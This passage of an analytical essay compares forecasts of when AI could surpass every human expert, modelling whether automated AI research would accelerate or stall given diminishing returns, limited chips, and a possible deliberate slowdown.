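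Since then Erdil has moved his median to 2040, roughly 15 years earlier than before, though "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean the same thing. Kokotajlo has also changed his forecast. Lifland and colleagues note that as recently as August he gave a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. AI better than every human expert is a harder milestone than a SAR, so his August answer to the debate's question would presumably have been below 50%.

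### The case for an early start

People who expect an early start argue that AI is already speeding up AI research, that each improvement brings the next one sooner, and that nothing seems likely to stop this soon.

The first point has the best evidence. Besides METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, Patel cites figures from the companies. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August.

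Neither figure measures progress directly. The $7,000 is a cost, and a researcher can spend seven times as much on agents without learning seven times as much. The 26% depends on how Anthropic decides who is leading. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with anything else, research would run 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. This is far below the roughly tenfold uplift Cotra infers from METR's estimate, so if Cotra is right, most of the gain must come from work that people still lead.

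Christiano worries that, in the short term, automation will rapidly raise the quantity and quality of labour that goes into AI research. Patel adds that today's AI already works at about ten times human speed, and that automated researchers wouldn't need to stop at night.

The third point rests on METR's report, which, according to Mowshowitz's summary, found neither bottlenecks nor strong diminishing returns. The analysis, which is mostly redacted, covered only about the next year. That is long enough to be relevant to whether the rapid phase starts in 2027, but Erdil's main doubt is about how far the phase would go once it started.

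Erdil doubts that there will be what he calls a software-only singularity, in which a company with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data has AI that uses both more and more efficiently to improve AI. This loop would continue through many tenfold improvements before it stopped, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to make this likely. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not once AI does all the research, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear as progress accelerates.

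### When the loop grows and when it fades

A small model shows what the argument turns on. Suppose AI does all the research at a company, so that research runs twice as fast whenever AI becomes twice as capable. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of capability needs more research than the last. How much more depends on what the company gets for its effort. Let each doubling of the total research done so far multiply capability by 2^r. Each new doubling of capability then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Because research is also going twice as fast by then, the new doubling takes

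2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles capability and the doublings speed up. If r is below 1, they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling the total research makes AI | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as capable | 6 months | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 19 months |
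| Twice as capable | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 months |
| 1.5 times as capable | 6 months | 9.8 | 16 | 26 | 43 | 101 months |

The top row shows an intelligence explosion. In the bottom row, AI does all the research, but progress still slows drastically unless the company buys more chips.

Sceptics often point out that ideas are getting harder to find. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. This finding is relevant but can't settle the dispute by itself, because an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty doesn't rise too quickly. Even in the top row, each doubling needs 1.55 times as much research as the one before.

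The acceleration of 2026 doesn't settle the dispute either. While AI is taking over research from people, the work speeds up whatever the value of r, because each task handed over frees people for the rest. A company whose AI went from leading 1% of its research to leading 26% would see faster progress in all three rows. This extra speedup ends when people have nothing left to hand over, and the rows diverge only after that. Erdil's doubts are therefore consistent with everything METR found.

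Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the real loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a strength of 1 is break-even, this implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, an improvement worth one doubling would lead to another 0.2 of a doubling, then 0.04 and so on, for a total of only 1.25 doublings.

In September, Naam argued, partly from OpenAI data, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. That argument now looks weak, because METR reported a doubling at Anthropic less than six weeks later. His point about diminishing returns still holds, since one year's speed-up is weak evidence about r. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and concedes that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

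### Chips, and ideas that only work at scale

The table leaves out experiments, which need chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and the stock of chips is fixed, AI that is twice as capable makes research only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. In the top row, each doubling then needs 1.55 times as much research at 1.4 times the speed, so it takes about 10% longer than the last, and progress gradually slows instead of exploding. Under these assumptions, an explosion would happen only if doubling the research effort made AI more than four times as capable.

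There is a good reply to this seemingly strong argument for a later date. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a company learns to train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the chips it already has. Both inputs then grow together, and the original table is roughly right again.

The reply works only if the results of small experiments also hold at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. The transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (which uses only part of a model for each word) help only in large models. An automated researcher with a small experiment budget might test such an idea in a small model, see no benefit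 and drop it.

Patel also uses the transformer as an example for the other side. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many of the pieces already existed. Patel takes this as a sign that AI research rewards persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, which AI has in abundance. But if Tillman is right, somebody would also have had to try the idea at a large enough scale to see that it worked. It is also much easier to see how the pieces fit together once somebody has combined them.

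### Work that is hard to score

Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where AI went from high-school problems to a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence AI can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields, but he argues that this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Proving a long list of conjectures helps mathematicians only indirectly, because they mostly want to understand something. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, even if nobody knows why.

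That argument is good on what companies want but less convincing on whether AI can supply it. Cindy Wu objected that improving a score is the easy part, and that most of the work of building AGI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) answers that good measures already exist. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could even train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it works out general relativity.

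Patel also argues that real advances tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it can also generate images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and people now use them for much else. But reasoning models are a mixed example, because their gains carried over so little to messy work in 2025.

Wu's objection was partly about data. Patel had helped to fund a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly through better filtering of text and the generation of synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without knowing any other subject. If that is typical, automated researchers could do it too, so the finding doesn't clearly favour the sceptics,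 even though AI inside a datacentre can't easily go out and collect data. The study covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so it doesn't show that AI could learn to run a factory or treat patients in the same way.

Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who writes about training language models, suggests in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* why so many company insiders disagree with the sceptics. He was often surprised to hear top industry researchers say that within a few years AI would do their jobs better than they do, and he concluded that they were seeing a massive acceleration in engineering. He agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years, and that this will make experiments much easier. But he doesn't expect it to make the models themselves dramatically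 different.

If Lambert is right, insiders are seeing real progress but extrapolating it too far. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations fits his view. Patel would answer that narrow progress is enough. He says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't edit his videos. But GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly every task, and Patel expects automated research to produce a gain that large in a single year. So the two could agree about what AI can do today and still disagree about whether more progress of the same kind will lead to general ability.

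### Slow adoption and sceptical starting points

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a June 2025 debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast that AI would be slow to reshape society. He is probably right about hospitals and law firms, but his argument has little bearing on Erdil and Kokotajlo's question, because AI could be better than every expert in 2028 even if most offices hadn't bought it. An AI company can also use its own model for research the day after training ends, without waiting for customers to adopt it.

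Adoption affects the date indirectly, because companies need money for chips and much of it has to come from customers or from investors who expect future customers. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. One possible answer is that customers can't buy the models a company keeps to itself. Another, which would count more against the early forecasts, is that progress has doubled mostly on well-specified tasks, which may not be the tasks customers most need help with.

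Williams also gives a more general reason for doubt: crazy things rarely happen, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This may explain more of the disagreement than any argument about chips, because two people who agree about how strong the evidence is can still reach very different conclusions if they start from different probabilities. Someone who starts with a 1% chance of an explosion in a given few years needs evidence of about 25 to 1 to reach Erdil's 20%, and about 100 to 1 to reach 50%. Someone who starts at 10% needs only about 9 to 1 to reach 50%.

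There is no agreed way to choose the starting probability for a forecast. Most years contain no technological revolution, but that base rate may be a poor guide to a year in which machines prove the Riemann hypothesis. Williams accepts that the forecasting record on AI capabilities seems to favour the people he disagrees with, and that no sceptical argument he knows of is conclusive. He thinks these arguments show at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale.

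### What company records could settle

Tillman and Davidson say that AI companies hold the data needed to settle these questions, and they discuss the case for making it public. The companies do seem to hold the data needed to settle several of the premises.

A company knows how it divides its chips between experiments and training, and what happened when it gave a team more chips without adding people. This information would test the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, and would show whether some of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra chips for experiments rather than from AI. A company also has records of ideas its researchers tried in small models and later in large ones. If most of the ideas that failed in small models also failed in large ones, Tillman's worry would be much weaker. Comparing the size of each past efficiency gain with the amount of research behind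 it would give an estimate of r.

But r describes past progress, and the dispute is partly about a range that nobody has reached. A feedback loop can stay above break-even through one tenfold gain and fall below it during the next. Learning efficiency must have some limit, but estimates of that limit are little more than guesses. One estimate, which Tillman doubts, extends the Chinchilla scaling rules to an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years.

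A company also has no data on whether an excellent automated AI researcher would soon master medicine or management, because no such researcher exists yet. How fast hospitals or armies would adopt such a system depends on people outside the company. Even the questions that private data can answer may stay open for a while, as METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's records suggests.

Events in 2027 will provide some public evidence. Erdil predicts that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. If robots are folding laundry at the end of 2027 and people are still directing AI research, that would favour Erdil. It would not be decisive, because Kokotajlo thinks full automation of research is only slightly more likely than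 not in 2027 and could come in 2028 or 2029.

### A deliberate slowdown

All of these dates would change if companies or governments chose to slow AI down. Christiano assumes they don't when he gives his one-in-three chance. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Kokotajlo also wants a substantial slowdown, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

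Planners need to lower a forecast that assumes no slowdown to account for the chance of one. Suppose someone gives a 55% chance that AI will be better than any expert before 2029 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.55, or about 41%. Comparing the 55% with another person's overall forecast would make the two people seem to disagree more than they do.

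If governments stopped frontier training in mid-2027 and no such AI existed by 2029, nobody could tell whether Erdil or Kokotajlo had been right about what would otherwise have happened. Most of the people giving the earliest dates are also asking for a pause, and their forecasts become less likely to come true if governments take them seriously.
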